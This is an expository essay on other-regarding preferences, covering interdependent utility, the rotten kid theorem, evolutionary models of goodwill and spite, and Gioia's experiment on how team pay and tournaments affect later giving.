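The product ad matters because each person's utility affects the other's. If Ana gains 1, Ben's utility rises by d, which raises hers by ad, which raises his again. Her total gain is 1 + ad + (ad)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − ad) if ad is between −1 and 1. If a = d = 2, each term is four times the last. The equations still have a solution, but 1 − ad is −3, so both people appear to gain whenever either loses money. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, take this example from David Pearce and call the solution absurd. If a = d = 1 and each person also has a material payoff of 1, there is no solution,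 because each person's utility would have to be 1 higher than the other's.

The condition ad < 1 still allows one person to care a great deal about the other. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) points out that it limits only feelings with the same sign. Ana can put a weight of 2 on Ben's utility if his weight on hers is below 1/2. If she adores him with a weight of 2 and he dislikes her with a weight of −1, the product is −2 and the formula gives sensible answers, but the echoes alternate in sign and keep growing. Adding them up step by step leads to the solution only if ad is also above −1.

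With more people, each person's utility can depend on the utilities of several others. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to show when such a system gives each person a single, well-defined utility for every way of dividing up goods. In the simplest case, the weights each person puts on everyone else's utility must add up to less than 1. More generally, it is enough that the weights add up to less than 1 after a suitable change in the units of each person's utility.

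A person can value a stranger's payoff because she cares about someone who cares about that stranger. Suppose Ana puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's utility, and Ben puts a weight of 0.8 on his daughter's. If these are the only such weights, Ana's utility includes 0.4 times the daughter's payoff. Because 0.4 is more than 1/3, Ana would give up 1 unit of her own payoff to give the daughter 3, even if they had never met.

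Ray and Vohra prove that when people affect one another only through such feelings, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, provided that utilities respond continuously to one another, stay bounded and are uniquely determined by people's choices. Suppose Ana's choices change only her own material payoff and Ben's change only his. At an equilibrium, neither can gain by changing course alone, and the theorem implies that no joint change can make one better off without making the other worse off.

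The theorem holds even if Ana and Ben hate each other. Suppose each puts a weight of −1/2 on the other's utility. They can't both gain from a pact in which each suffers for the other's pleasure. If Ana gives up 2, Ben gains 1, so he will agree to give up less than 1 in return. His loss is then worth less than 0.5 to Ana, which doesn't make up for the 2 she gave up.

The theorem doesn't cover the donation game, because Ana's gift goes directly into Ben's payoff. If a and d are both 0.2, Ana and Ben's affection for each other is too mild to make either of them give. Each keeps the money and has a utility of 0, though both would have a utility of 2.5 if both gave.

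Strong affection can also leave both people worse off than they could be if they have no way to act on it. Heifetz and colleagues adapt an example of Bergstrom's in which Romeo and Juliet each have one portion of spaghetti and can buy or sell spaghetti only for their own plates. Romeo puts a weight of 2 on Juliet's happiness, and she puts a weight of 1/4 on his. In the market equilibrium each eats one portion, which gives Romeo a utility of 6 and Juliet 2.5. Moving about 0.7 of Romeo's portion to Juliet's plate would raise these to roughly 6.3 and 2.9. Romeo would hand over most of that himself, but the market only lets him decide how much he eats.

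The same equations can describe agents with no feelings. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, firms' profits add to national income, which raises demand for one another's goods. The "affection" in the equations is then only each firm's financial stake in the others' profits.

### The rotten kid theorem

One person's goodwill can also give someone else a stake in the group's income. Gary Becker argued in 1974 that a selfish child will act to raise the whole family's income if a caring parent shares money with the child. Economists call this the rotten kid theorem.

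Suppose a parent earns 30 and a child earns 10. The parent wants them to have equal incomes, so he gives the child 10 and each has 20. If the child then pays 1 to raise the parent's income by 3, their incomes before sharing become 33 and 9. The parent now gives the child 12, and each ends up with 21, so the child is 1 better off. The child would also refuse to take an extra 1 if this cost the parent 3, because each would then end up with 19.

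The child will help whenever the benefit b is greater than the cost c. Under the stake rule, an agent with a stake of 1/2 helps only if b is greater than 2c. The child's condition is easier to meet because the parent's equal split gives the child half of the benefit and also refunds half of the child's cost.

A parent can care about a child and still not split the money. A parent with a fixed regard weight below 1 would give the child nothing, because the parent values keeping a dollar more than the child having it, while one with a weight above 1 would hand over everything. A parent in Fehr and Schmidt's model would equalise incomes if β were above 1/2, because each dollar handed over narrows the gap by two dollars.

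In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), Theodore Bergstrom showed that the theorem needs stronger conditions than Becker's argument suggested. The parent must choose the transfer after seeing what the child has done. The parent must also want the child to have some of any increase in what the family has to share, which an equal split guarantees.

The most demanding condition is that money can make up for other losses. Suppose that helping takes up an afternoon worth 2 to the child and raises the parent's income by 3. The family gains 1 overall, but if the parent only splits the extra income evenly, the child gains 1.5, loses 2, and so won't help. A parent who cared about the child's happiness might pay extra for the lost afternoon. For this to work reliably, Bergstrom required that a dollar be worth as much in utility to one family member as to another, whatever they have done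 and however they have divided the money. He called this conditional transferable utility. It can fail if the child's own choices change what money is worth to the child. A child who takes up skiing may get more out of each extra dollar and so be given a larger allowance, even if the family as a whole is worse off.

The child helps only while the parent evens out their incomes. If the parent switches to a fixed allowance of 10, the child has 20 by doing nothing and 19 by paying to help, so the child doesn't help and the parent loses the 3. The same happens if the child earns 30 and the parent 10. The parent would like to even out their incomes but can't take the child's money, so there is no transfer and the child would get nothing back for paying 1 to help. The child's regard weight is still zero after years of sharing an income with a loving parent.

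### How common each type is

Researchers can estimate regard by having people choose repeatedly between an equal split with a stranger and various unequal ones. Their choices show how they value the stranger's payoff when they are ahead and when they are behind. The table gives the range of results Fehr and Charness collect from five samples of students and four surveys of broader populations in Denmark, Germany and the United States. All the choices involved real money, and the participants were anonymous.

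| Type | Students | Broader population |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (never values the other's payoff negatively) | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequality-averse (positive when ahead, negative when behind) | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Spiteful or envious (never values it positively) | 2–10% | 8–14% |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |

A few people fitted none of the types. The columns differ mostly because inequality aversion is rare among students and common among other people. Much of the laboratory evidence on cooperation comes from students, so it may overstate how many people are selfish.

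The estimated share of selfish people also depends on the method. When researchers used a computer to group people without defining the types in advance, 15–33% of participants in one Danish and two Swiss samples fell into a predominantly selfish group. The Danish figure was 32.5%, compared with 20% in the Danish survey that used the predefined types.

These figures show whether people have positive or negative regard for others, but not how strong it is. A person with a weight of 0.05 counts as altruistic but would still refuse to give in the donation game, so the table doesn't show how many people would pass the 1/3 threshold. The choices also involved strangers rather than the colleagues and rivals whom shared incentives might lead people to care about or resent.

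The German survey covered the same panel in 2016 and 2018. The inequality-averse share rose from 65% to 68%, and the selfish share from 5% to 8%. Fehr and Charness take this as a sign that preferences are stable. But the shares could stay similar even if some people switched types, so they are weaker evidence about whether any one person's regard for others changes.

### What determines the weight

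Some evidence suggests that regard changes with the situation. People in strategic games appear to dislike being behind much more than people in dictator games do, and to dislike being ahead less. Fehr and Charness note that players in strategic games are more likely to see each other as opponents. If that explains the difference, seeing the other player as an opponent lowers regard, at least during the game. But people may also reject a low offer in an ultimatum game to punish the proposer's greed, and in a model that leaves out intentions, this will look like a dislike of having less.

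Regard can also appear to change even when the payoffs from giving or keeping stay the same. Capraro and Perc describe dictator games in which some people who would have given money preferred to leave the game when they could. In others, people were less likely to give when they could also take money from the recipient. Asking people beforehand what they thought was morally right made them give more, and the effect carried over to a prisoner's dilemma they played next. Capraro and Perc conclude that people follow personal norms about what is right, beyond any concern for payoffs. On that view, an estimate of α partly measures which norm a person had in mind at the time.

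Adding more terms to the utility function may not help much. The encyclopedia entry *Preferences, Interdependent* argues that people's surroundings shape their regard for others in ways researchers poorly understand, and that the way to understand them is to study how people perceive a decision. Fehr and Charness also list the determinants of social preferences among the field's open questions.

Most of these models take the size of a person's regard as given and describe its effects. None has a term for whether Ana's pay depends on Ben's. With a fixed weight, she cares about him equally under team pay, in a tournament and after both have ended. In Levine's model her regard changes only with what she learns about his character, and in Fehr and Schmidt's only with which of them has more. A theory in which working together makes Ana fond of Ben would have to explain where α comes from. Evolutionary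 models try to do this by treating α as a product of selection.

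## How selection can favour goodwill or spite

Suppose Ana and Ben inherited their regard weights from their parents, or copied them from people whose shops were doing well. Ana weights Ben's payoff by α when she decides what to do, but how many people inherit or copy that weight from her depends only on what she earns. Whether kindness spreads or dies out therefore depends on whether kind people earn more than selfish ones.

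Economists use the term *indirect evolutionary approach* for models in which selection acts on what agents want, which then determines what they do. In older evolutionary models, selection acts directly on behaviour. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, trace the indirect approach to work by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari in 1992. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, points out that people face many kinds of interaction, and that evolution would have had to supply a separate automatic response to each if selection acted directly on behaviour.

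A preference is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone has it, the few people with any other preference earn less. Selfishness can fail to be stable when people can see one another's preferences. If Ben can see that Ana is kind, he will adjust his behaviour, and she may gain more from his adjustment than she gives up by being kind. If he did the same thing whatever she wanted, she would earn more by maximising her own material payoff than by pursuing any other goal.

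### Two shops on one street

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, analysed when this happens. In a game of the kind they studied, Ana opens her bookshop for x₁ hours and Ben opens his café for x₂, measured in some large unit such as a full working week. Her takings per unit of time are 1 + m·x₂ − x₁. They fall as she stays open longer, because the extra hours are quieter. If m is positive, they rise with Ben's hours, because his café brings people to the street. Her payoff is therefore

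π₁ = x₁(1 + m·x₂ − x₁),

and Ben's is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. Each knows the other's regard weight.

Ana maximises π₁ + α₁π₂. Staying open a little longer also raises Ben's payoff, by m·x₂ per unit, so she stops when

1 + m·x₂ − 2x₁ + α₁·m·x₂ = 0.

Ben does the same. Solving his version of the equation for x₂ gives

x₂ = (1 + m(1 + α₂)x₁)/2.

He therefore opens k = m(1 + α₂)/2 more for each extra unit that Ana opens, so k is the slope of his best reply.

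Which weight would earn Ana the most money? Someone who cared only about money but knew that Ben would follow her with slope k would choose her hours so that

1 + m·x₂ − 2x₁ + k·m·x₁ = 0.

The last term is what she gains because Ben responds. The two conditions for Ana match when α₁x₂ = k·x₁. If she and Ben have the same weight, they also keep the same hours, so α = k. The stable regard weight equals the slope of the other person's best reply. Since k depends on α too, we have α = m(1 + α)/2, and so

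α = m/(2 − m).

Alex Possajennikov proved in 2000 that this is the only stable weight in the game, according to DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton's *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. A person with this weight doesn't need to work out how Ben will respond, because she likes him enough to act as if she had.

For m = 0.5 the stable weight is 1/3. The table shows what a person earns, depending on her own weight and her partner's.

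| | Partner is selfish | Partner has weight 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 0.444 | 0.465 |
| **Weight 1/3** | 0.446 | 0.469 |

Whether the partner is kind or selfish, a kind person earns more than a selfish person would with the same partner. When a kind person meets a selfish one, the kind person earns 0.446 and the selfish person earns 0.465. Kindness still spreads in a large population of selfish people, because nearly all of them meet each other and earn 0.444, which is less than the kind person's 0.446.

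Two people who valued each other's payoff as much as their own would each earn 0.5, the most that both can get. But such generosity isn't stable, because someone who joined a population of these people and valued others' payoffs only a third as much as their own would earn 0.52.

### When shared benefits favour spite

If Ben opens a second bookshop instead of a café, his hours reduce Ana's takings and m is negative. With m = −0.5, the stable weight is −0.2. Two shopkeepers with that weight earn 0.156 each, less than the 0.160 each that two selfish shopkeepers earn, so selection has made everyone poorer.

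Alger explains how this can happen with two people who fish in the same lake, which is the same game in other units. Selfish fishers each make an effort of 4 and earn 16. If one of them puts a weight of −0.5 on the other's payoff, she raises her effort to 4.52. This leaves fewer fish for her partner, who cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful fisher now earns 16.02. This tiny gain is enough for spite to spread, but when two spiteful fishers meet, they earn only 14.8 each.

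In these examples, m determines both whether Ben's hours benefit Ana and whether they make a further hour of her own more worthwhile. Actions are *strategic complements* if one person doing more makes it worthwhile for the other to do more, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes it worthwhile for the other to do less. The sign of the stable weight depends on which of these the actions are, because that determines whether Ben works more when Ana does.

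Suppose two neighbours look after a shared garden, putting in amounts of work x₁ and x₂, for a total of G. Each gains 2G − G²/2 from the garden and loses the square of their own contribution in effort. Both benefit equally from any work either does, but the first hours of weeding help most, so the more one neighbour does, the less the other's work adds.

Selfish neighbours each contribute 0.5 and get 1.25. The same reasoning as before gives a stable weight of √3 − 2, or about −0.27. A neighbour with this weight contributes 0.39, and her selfish partner raises his contribution to 0.54 to keep the garden tidy. She gets 1.27 and he gets 1.14. Once everyone has this weight, each gets 1.15. So people can have a common interest in every hour of work and still evolve to be slightly spiteful towards each other.

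The same problem can arise in nature. Akçay's *Evolution of motivations and behavioral responses* gives driving off predators as an example of complementary actions and feeding offspring as one of substitutes. Two parents have an equal interest in their chicks, but either can feed them less if the other will make up for it.

Team pay is a case in between. When Ana and Ben pack boxes separately and split the proceeds, the number he packs has no effect on what she gains from packing another. If neither responds to the other's effort, the slope is zero, and so is the stable weight. If instead Ana folded the boxes and Ben filled them, neither could get much done without the other, and each would benefit from being visibly fond of the other.

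Julio Rotemberg made a similar argument about co-workers in *Human Relations in the Workplace* (1994). In his model, workers come to care about a colleague when doing so is in their own interest, which is the case only if their efforts are complements. Feelings can change during a person's working life, unlike in the evolutionary models, so his model comes closer to the claim that Ana grows fond of Ben because they work together. But it does not imply that she would grow fond of someone merely because they share a bonus.

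### What else could spread

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed that selfishness is unstable in a wide range of games in which people can see each other's preferences and vary their actions smoothly. The shops when m = 0 are one exception. We can't tell from this result alone which preference will replace selfishness, because that depends on which alternatives can arise.

In the shop game, a weight of 1/3 is stable only against other fixed weights. Suppose a few newcomers treat everyone else as a person with that weight would, but open for longer when they meet each other, and so each earn 0.5. They earn as much as the residents when they meet residents and more when they meet each other, so they spread. Game theorists call this a *secret handshake*. In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed for every possible preference and found that, when preferences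 are visible, only efficient outcomes can be stable. In the shop game, that would mean both players earning 0.5.

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider a simpler newcomer, who keeps the same hours whatever the other person is like. On a street where everyone has a weight of 1/3, a shopkeeper who always opens for 0.75 earns the same 0.469 as everyone else, so selection doesn't remove him. He also saves the effort of working out a best reply. If that effort would reduce his earnings even slightly, the only stable strategy is to keep the hours that two selfish people would keep, because being visibly kind to someone who won't respond brings nothing in return.

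But people play many different games. Someone with fixed habits has to learn a separate one for each game, while someone with a regard weight can apply it to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations that played two versions of the shop game, with a penalty for each separate number in a player's strategy. When the penalty was large enough, the population came to consist of people with a regard weight. The weight was positive or negative depending on the mix of games, with some bias toward altruism when helpful and harmful versions were equally common. When the effects on the other person were weak, or one version was very rare, a single fixed action did better.

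This is a plausible reason for general goodwill to exist, though the simulations are weak evidence that it explains human goodwill. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for complexity at roughly the lowest level that produced the result, and they acknowledge that it might look unrealistically large. They also found that the penalty could protect spite, because a secret handshake is a complicated strategy and so can't easily displace a population that is doing badly.

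### When nobody can see who is kind

All this assumes that Ben can see Ana's regard weight. Suppose he can't, and that he and nearly everyone else are selfish. Ben opens for 0.667, which is best against a typical partner. With a weight of 1/3 and m = 0.5, Ana opens for 0.722 and earns 0.441, a little less than the usual 0.444. Her kindness no longer changes what Ben does, so she gets nothing in return for the earnings she gives up.

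If nearly everyone has a weight of 1/3, they each open for 0.75 and earn 0.469. A selfish person whom they can't recognise opens for 0.69 and earns slightly more, 0.473.

The argument applies to any game. If people aren't already doing what is best for their own material payoffs, someone who does can enter unnoticed and earn more. Ely and Yilankaya, and separately Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, made this argument in 2001. Tu and Juang (2018) report in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* that Ok and Vega-Redondo found selfish preferences stable in a very wide range of environments, provided that people interact in groups that are small relative to the population.

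When preferences are hidden, selection favours selfish behaviour but not necessarily selfish preferences, because it can't remove goodwill that is too mild to affect what people do. A regard weight of 0.2 in the donation game is one example.

Cooperation can have a chance even if Ben sees Ana's preferences imperfectly. Suppose a few people in a population of non-givers give only when they recognise one of their own kind, and that they recognise each other one time in ten. They lose nothing when they meet anyone else. When they meet each other, each gains 2 × 1/10, or 0.2, on average, which is more than non-givers earn from anybody. Tu and Juang give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable for any positive probability of seeing the other's preferences.

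This shows that mutual refusal can break down, but not that goodwill will last. Tu and Juang study which outcomes are stable, but people with many different preferences could reach the same outcome.

### Faking kindness

If people treat Ana better because she looks kind, a selfish person would benefit from looking kind too. Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001. He and Arthur Robson later argued that a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes may reveal someone's feelings, but that such signals also evolved, so a theory can't just assume they are reliable.

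*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models how the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences. Each agent has a preference and a level of cleverness, and greater cleverness carries a larger fitness penalty. When two agents of different levels meet, the cleverer one has some chance of fooling the other completely about what it intends to do. Otherwise, they see each other's preferences.

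Heller and Mohlin find that, outside special cases, only efficient outcomes can be stable, and that they are stable only if the cleverness needed to deceive others is burdensome enough. The loss from extra cleverness, divided by the probability that it will fool an opponent at the lowest level of cleverness, must always exceed what an agent could gain by cheating.

In the donation game that gain is 1, so the ratio must be above 1. Suppose being clever enough to deceive lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2. If the deception works half the time, a cheat gains 0.5 on average, which is more than she loses, and mutual giving isn't stable. If it works only one time in ten, she gains 0.1 on average and ends up worse off. When cheating brings a net gain, mutual refusal isn't stable either, because it is inefficient, so the model has no stable population for this game.

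In the model, equally clever agents can always read each other. Heller and Mohlin relax this assumption only in an extension. If cheats could also fool one another, a population of kind people would be harder to sustain.

### Meeting your own kind

Kindness can survive even when nobody can see who is kind, if kind people tend to meet each other. Suppose Ana meets someone of her own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of a population that mostly keeps its money. If she gives in the donation game, she gets 2 with probability r and −1 the rest of the time, for an average of 3r − 1. Giving spreads if r is above 1/3, or above c/b in general. Relatives, the subject of Hamilton's rule, are an example of people who share a type and often meet.

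In 2013, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied this kind of matching, called *assortment*, when nobody can see anyone else's preferences. They found that selection favours *homo moralis*, a person who puts some weight on her own payoff and the rest, her moral weight, on the payoff she would get if the other person did the same as her. The stable moral weight equals the degree of assortment. In the donation game, if Ana has a moral weight of r, she puts weight 1 − r on the 1 she loses by giving and weight r on the 2 she would gain if both gave. The total is 3r − 1, so she gives when r is above 1/3, which is exactly when giving spreads.

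This moral motive differs from goodwill toward Ben, as Alger illustrates with the stag hunt. A hunter can catch a hare alone, worth 1, or join another hunter to catch a stag, worth more than 1 to each. Someone who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Suppose Ana knows that Ben is hunting hare. If she cared about his payoff as much as her own, she would hunt hare too, because chasing a stag would lose her the hare and do nothing for him. A purely moral Ana would chase the stag anyway, because that would be best if both did it.

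Assortment can arise just because children settle near their parents, even if nobody can recognise kindness. Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, simulated this on a 30-by-30 grid with 60% of squares occupied. Agents played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and chose whatever maximised a weighted average of their own payoff and their neighbours'. Each agent inherited the weight on its neighbours' payoffs, which Grund and colleagues call friendliness, but reproduced according to its own payoff only.

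All the agents started out selfish. When offspring settled on random empty squares, they stayed selfish. When offspring took the empty square nearest to their parent, friendliness stayed low for some time and then rose suddenly within a few generations. Agents who would cooperate with anyone usually did badly and left few offspring. But now and then one was born among neighbours who were friendly enough to cooperate once others did. That single agent could get the whole neighbourhood to cooperate, and the agents living there then had more offspring than defectors elsewhere.

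Agents in this simulation gained little by defecting. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 1.1 for defecting on a cooperator, so a friendliness of about 0.05 was enough to make an agent cooperate with cooperators. Mutation alone would bring average friendliness to 0.2, four times that level. Grund and colleagues describe their mutations as tending to undermine friendliness, because four in five made a child less friendly than its parent, but the rarer upward mutations were large. Selection still explains why local and random settlement led to different results, but mutation supplied much of the friendliness that the sudden change depended on.

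### Spite in small populations

Agents in that simulation competed against everyone on the grid to reproduce, so a neighbour's success barely reduced their own chances. In a small population, it reduces them more. A behaviour spreads when agents who adopt it earn more than the rest, and they can do this by making the rest worse off.

Heller and Mohlin credit Mark Schaffer with showing in 1988 that spite can evolve in finite populations. If Ana, in a population of n people, gives up 1 unit of payoff to reduce Ben's by 3, the average payoff of the others falls by 3/(n − 1). With three people that is 1.5, so she gains on them, but with five it is only 0.75, so she falls behind. In effect, selection favours acting as if she put a weight of −1/(n − 1) on each other person's payoff. This equals her stake in a rival in a tournament of n people, because members of a population of fixed size compete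 for places in the next generation as they would for prizes in a tournament.

A small population also makes it harder for visible goodwill to spread. In the shop game with m = 0.5, the kind person earned 0.446 when she met a selfish one, who earned 0.465. His earnings noticeably raise the selfish group's average in a small population but have a negligible effect in a large one. If one person with a weight of 1/3 appears among selfish people who pair up at random, she earns more than their average only when the population has at least 13 members.

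Because her ancestors competed for a few places, Ana could feel such spite toward a stranger whose success makes no difference to her. But the effect is weak unless competition is very local or the spiteful individual loses very little by doing harm. In a population of 101, selection would favour giving up one unit of fitness to hurt someone only if the victim lost more than 100 units.

### Choosing partners

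Unlike in the earlier models, people in Wang and Wu's model can choose whom to deal with. Any two can leave their partners and form a new pair if both would prefer it. This hurts selfish types, who may be stuck with a bad outcome, such as mutual refusal, while other pairs do better.

Selection can also hurt people who are too generous. Suppose two partners can choose between a job that earns one of them 4 and the other 1, and an easier job that earns them 2 each. A person who cares only about the total prefers the first job, even if she always gets the 1, and a selfish partner would be happy to keep her because he gets 4 instead of 2.

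Wang and Wu show that no fixed regard weight from 0 to 1 does well in every game. They identify two more complicated preferences that do well in every game if people can see each other's types. Someone with the first preference wants the pair to earn as much as possible and, once that is settled, wants the largest share she can get. Two such people might take the job worth 5 and toss a coin for the larger share. Someone with the second, which they call *parochial*, values an interaction only if her partner is of her own type, and then wants the highest total for the pair.

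If types are hidden, only the parochial preference reliably keeps its advantage. A person of the first type may hesitate to leave a bad partner, because the replacement might be another type pretending to be hers. A parochial person gets nothing she values from other types, so she risks nothing by leaving them. People of her type therefore end up with each other and cooperate fully.

This kind of goodwill is demanding and narrow. A parochial person would not care about Ben if he were of another type, even if they had shared all their earnings for years. The model also assumes that people can freely find new partners and agree on what to do, which is harder in practice, for example on a street with only two shops.

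Refusing to deal with selfish people can also protect kindness toward outsiders who give nothing back. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated farms run by AI agents that had to trade with each other to make beer. Each agent followed a short written constitution, which others could read before trading. Agents could send beer to humans or use it to expand their farms. Those that simply shared soon lost out to selfish ones that expanded faster. Sharing lasted longer when agents also refused to trade with non-sharers, but it eventually collapsed. The most durable constitution had agents share and exclude others only when enough of the population did the same. Chassang notes that designers can choose whether such agents see each other's preferences, whereas evolution didn't guarantee that humans could.

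### From motives to behaviour

Most agents have to judge each other by what they do, because their constitutions are rarely visible. *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives* (Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues, 2009) presents a model in which behaviour is enough for regard for others to evolve. The model has two time scales. Within an interaction, each animal keeps adjusting its behaviour in whatever direction feels more rewarding, until neither can improve. Over generations, selection changes what the animals find rewarding, according to the payoffs they end up with.

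In one of Akçay's examples, two capuchin monkeys have different foods and can give some to each other. A monkey's payoff is the square root of what it receives minus the square of what it gives. A selfish monkey gives nothing, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that a monkey's sense of reward is its own payoff multiplied by the other's payoff raised to a power β, so that it is selfish at β = 0 and values both payoffs equally at β = 1. The stable value of β is about 0.32, at which each monkey gives about 0.19 and gets a payoff of 0.40. Two selfish monkeys would get nothing.

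One monkey's gift does not change what the other gains or loses by giving, so the actions are neither complements nor substitutes. A fixed regard weight would therefore evolve to zero. Goodwill survives here because the two payoffs are multiplied. A monkey that receives more food is better off and becomes more willing to give, so giving leads the other monkey to give more in return. Akçay and colleagues found that complementary payoffs raise the stable level of regard further.

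However, the model counts only the payoffs the monkeys get after they have finished adjusting to each other, so it does not cover a monkey that takes food and leaves at once. Selection might also act on how agents learn to respond. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) argues that selfish learning rules are unstable when people play repeatedly.

Akçay points out that the monkeys' generosity isn't altruism in the biological sense, because it increases the giver's own success. But it is a real preference by the removal test. Suppose an experimenter fixed the partner's gift at 0.19, regardless of what the first monkey did. The first monkey would earn 0.43 by giving nothing and 0.40 by giving 0.19 as before. It would still give the 0.19, because it wants its partner to do well. Selection would remove the motive only over later generations, if partners kept ignoring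 what they received.

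## How team pay and competition change later giving

Firms can change how they pay people much faster than selection can change what people want. An experimenter can test whether pay affects people's regard for each other by paying similar people in different ways, ending the arrangement and then seeing how they divide money. Gioia (2024) did this with 160 students at the University of Edinburgh in *Incentive-Induced Social Tie and Subsequent Altruism and Cooperation*.

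The students worked in random pairs at separate computers. Each student spent five minutes identifying the value and country of euro coins, and the average student got about 25 right. The experiment used three pay schemes.

| Scheme | What a student earned | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pay | £0.20 for each coin the student identified | 54 |
| Team pay | £0.10 for each coin that either partner identified | 52 |
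| Tournament | £0.40 a coin for the higher scorer, nothing for the other | 54 |

Under team pay, Ana would earn as much from a coin that Ben identified as from one of her own, whereas in the tournament his coin could cost her all her earnings from the task. The partners could not help or obstruct each other during the task, and scores did not differ significantly between the schemes.

After the five minutes, each student saw both scores, and the pay scheme ended. The students then made decisions about money for themselves and the same partner, who would never learn what they had chosen. In each scheme, 24 students began with 44 small dictator games. The rest, 28 under team pay and 30 under each of the other schemes, began with a public good game. Everyone then played the other game, but Gioia analysed only the game each student played first, because it could have influenced the second.

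Gioia's experiment is close to a clean removal test. Her participants gave to the person they had worked with or against, whereas Peysakhovich and Rand's gave to strangers after the incentive had ended. Gioia's results can therefore show regard for that person in particular.

### Forty-four choices

In each dictator game, the student chose between two ways of paying the pair, one more generous to the partner. The games differed in how much the student would lose by choosing the generous option. In the table, the student's own payoff comes first, and the last column shows the minimum fixed regard weight a person would need to choose the generous option.

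| Type of game | Number | Example | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive giving | 9 | 9, 7 or 7, 8 | above 2 |
| Zero-sum giving | 9 | 9, 8 or 8, 9 | above 1 |
| Cheap giving | 9 | 7, 8 or 6, 10 | above 1/2 |
| Envy | 9 | 8, 6 or 8, 9 | above 0 |
| Spite | 8 | 8, 7 or 10, 10 | above −2/3 |

Even when giving costs little, it takes more goodwill than giving in the donation game, where a weight just above 1/3 on the other person's payoff is enough. In the spite games, the generous option pays both people more, so only someone with considerable ill will or a strong dislike of being behind would refuse it.

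Students chose the generous option more often after team pay than after competition or individual pay. Overall, they were about as generous to competitors as to partners who were paid individually.

In Gioia's regressions, students under individual pay were 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option for each extra unit it gave them, and 6.7 points more likely for each extra unit it gave their partner. The partner effect was about 9 points for teammates and 5 for competitors. Dividing the partner effect by the student's own gives a regard weight of 0.42 under individual pay, 0.67 for teammates and 0.37 for competitors. These weights are rough because they apply to the start of the task and ignore the regression's separate terms for inequality.

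There is fairly strong evidence that teammates cared more about their partners' payoffs than competitors did (p = 0.008), and weaker evidence that they cared more than people with individual pay did (p = 0.109).

The effect of team pay also faded as students worked through the 44 choices. In a regression that allows for this fading, a unit for a teammate initially counted for about 4 percentage points more than a unit for a partner under individual pay. By the end, the difference was less than 1 point. If team pay created a preference, much of it disappeared before students finished the task.

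Students' feelings about their partners showed most clearly when generosity was free. In the envy games, an extra unit for the partner raised the chance of the generous choice by 10.7 percentage points under individual pay, 15.5 for teammates and 7.4 for competitors. In the spite games, students almost never turned down money to hold their partner back when they would stay ahead anyway, whoever the partner was. Students turned down money more often when the generous option would leave the partner ahead, especially if the partner was a competitor.

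Gioia compares the shares of generous choices and concludes that competition increased envy and spite. Her tests for these comparisons are one-sided, which makes it easier for a difference to count as significant. In her regressions, the differences between competitors and people paid individually are no larger than their standard errors, so the main experiment gives only weak evidence that competition increased envy and spite.

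In the public good game, each student had £10 and could put any part of it into a common pool. The experimenter multiplied the pool by 1.4 and divided it equally between the two partners. Each pound contributed cost the student 30p and gave the partner 70p, so a student with a fixed regard weight above 3/7 would contribute.

Average contributions were £5.25 after team pay, £4.42 after the tournament and £3.33 after individual pay. Gioia reports that contributions were significantly higher after team pay than after the tournament or individual pay, which did not differ significantly from each other. However, she gives a p-value of 0.003 for the gap between team pay and the tournament, and 0.030 for the larger gap between team pay and individual pay, although the groups were nearly the same size. This is hard to explain, so it would be unwise to read much into the order of the two lower figures.

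### Debts and labels

Team pay linked the students' payoffs, but it also meant that some students owed part of their earnings to their partner's work. Suppose Ana identifies 20 coins and Ben identifies 30. Under team pay each earns £5, but under individual pay Ana would have earned £4 and Ben £6. If Ana then gives Ben money, she may be paying him back. Gioia found that the extra giving after team pay did come from the students who had contributed less to the team's total.

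Repayment doesn't explain why the better performers in Gioia's experiment, who owed their partners nothing, were less envious and less spiteful after team pay and put more into the common pool. Their contributions are the best evidence in the experiment that team pay produced some goodwill. But people may also contribute because they expect a teammate to do the same, and Gioia did not try to separate these motives.

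Literal repayment would be a strange motive in any case, given the payment rules. Participants earned money from only one of the experiment's four tasks, which a computer chose at random. If it chose a dictator game, the coin task paid nothing, so nobody had gained from a teammate's better score. A student who had thought this through would have seen no debt to repay, but might still have felt one, much as people can feel they owe a drink to a friend who offered them one but never bought it.

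The instructions also described the partner as "your teammate", "your competitor" or "the other person". Gioia calls this a form of priming, in which a cue brings a certain kind of relationship to mind. Wording alone also changed behavior in an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, which Carpenter describes in *Endogenous Social Preferences* (2005). People made much lower ultimatum offers when the instructions called them buyers and sellers instead of A and B. Carpenter warns that they may have offered less because they thought a buyer would accept less, not because they cared less about each other.

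An experimenter could separate the effect of the word "teammate" from the effect of shared pay by sharing the earnings without mentioning teammates, or by calling people teammates while paying them individually. Gioia did neither. The way the effect faded would fit a cue that wears off, but students may also have tired of being generous.

Students' ratings of their own impulsiveness, on a scale from 0 to 10, provide another hint. Team pay increased giving most among those who rated themselves more impulsive than average, as expected if the word "teammate" prompted a quick response. But the other students were also less envious and spiteful toward teammates. Each subgroup had only about a dozen students per pay scheme.

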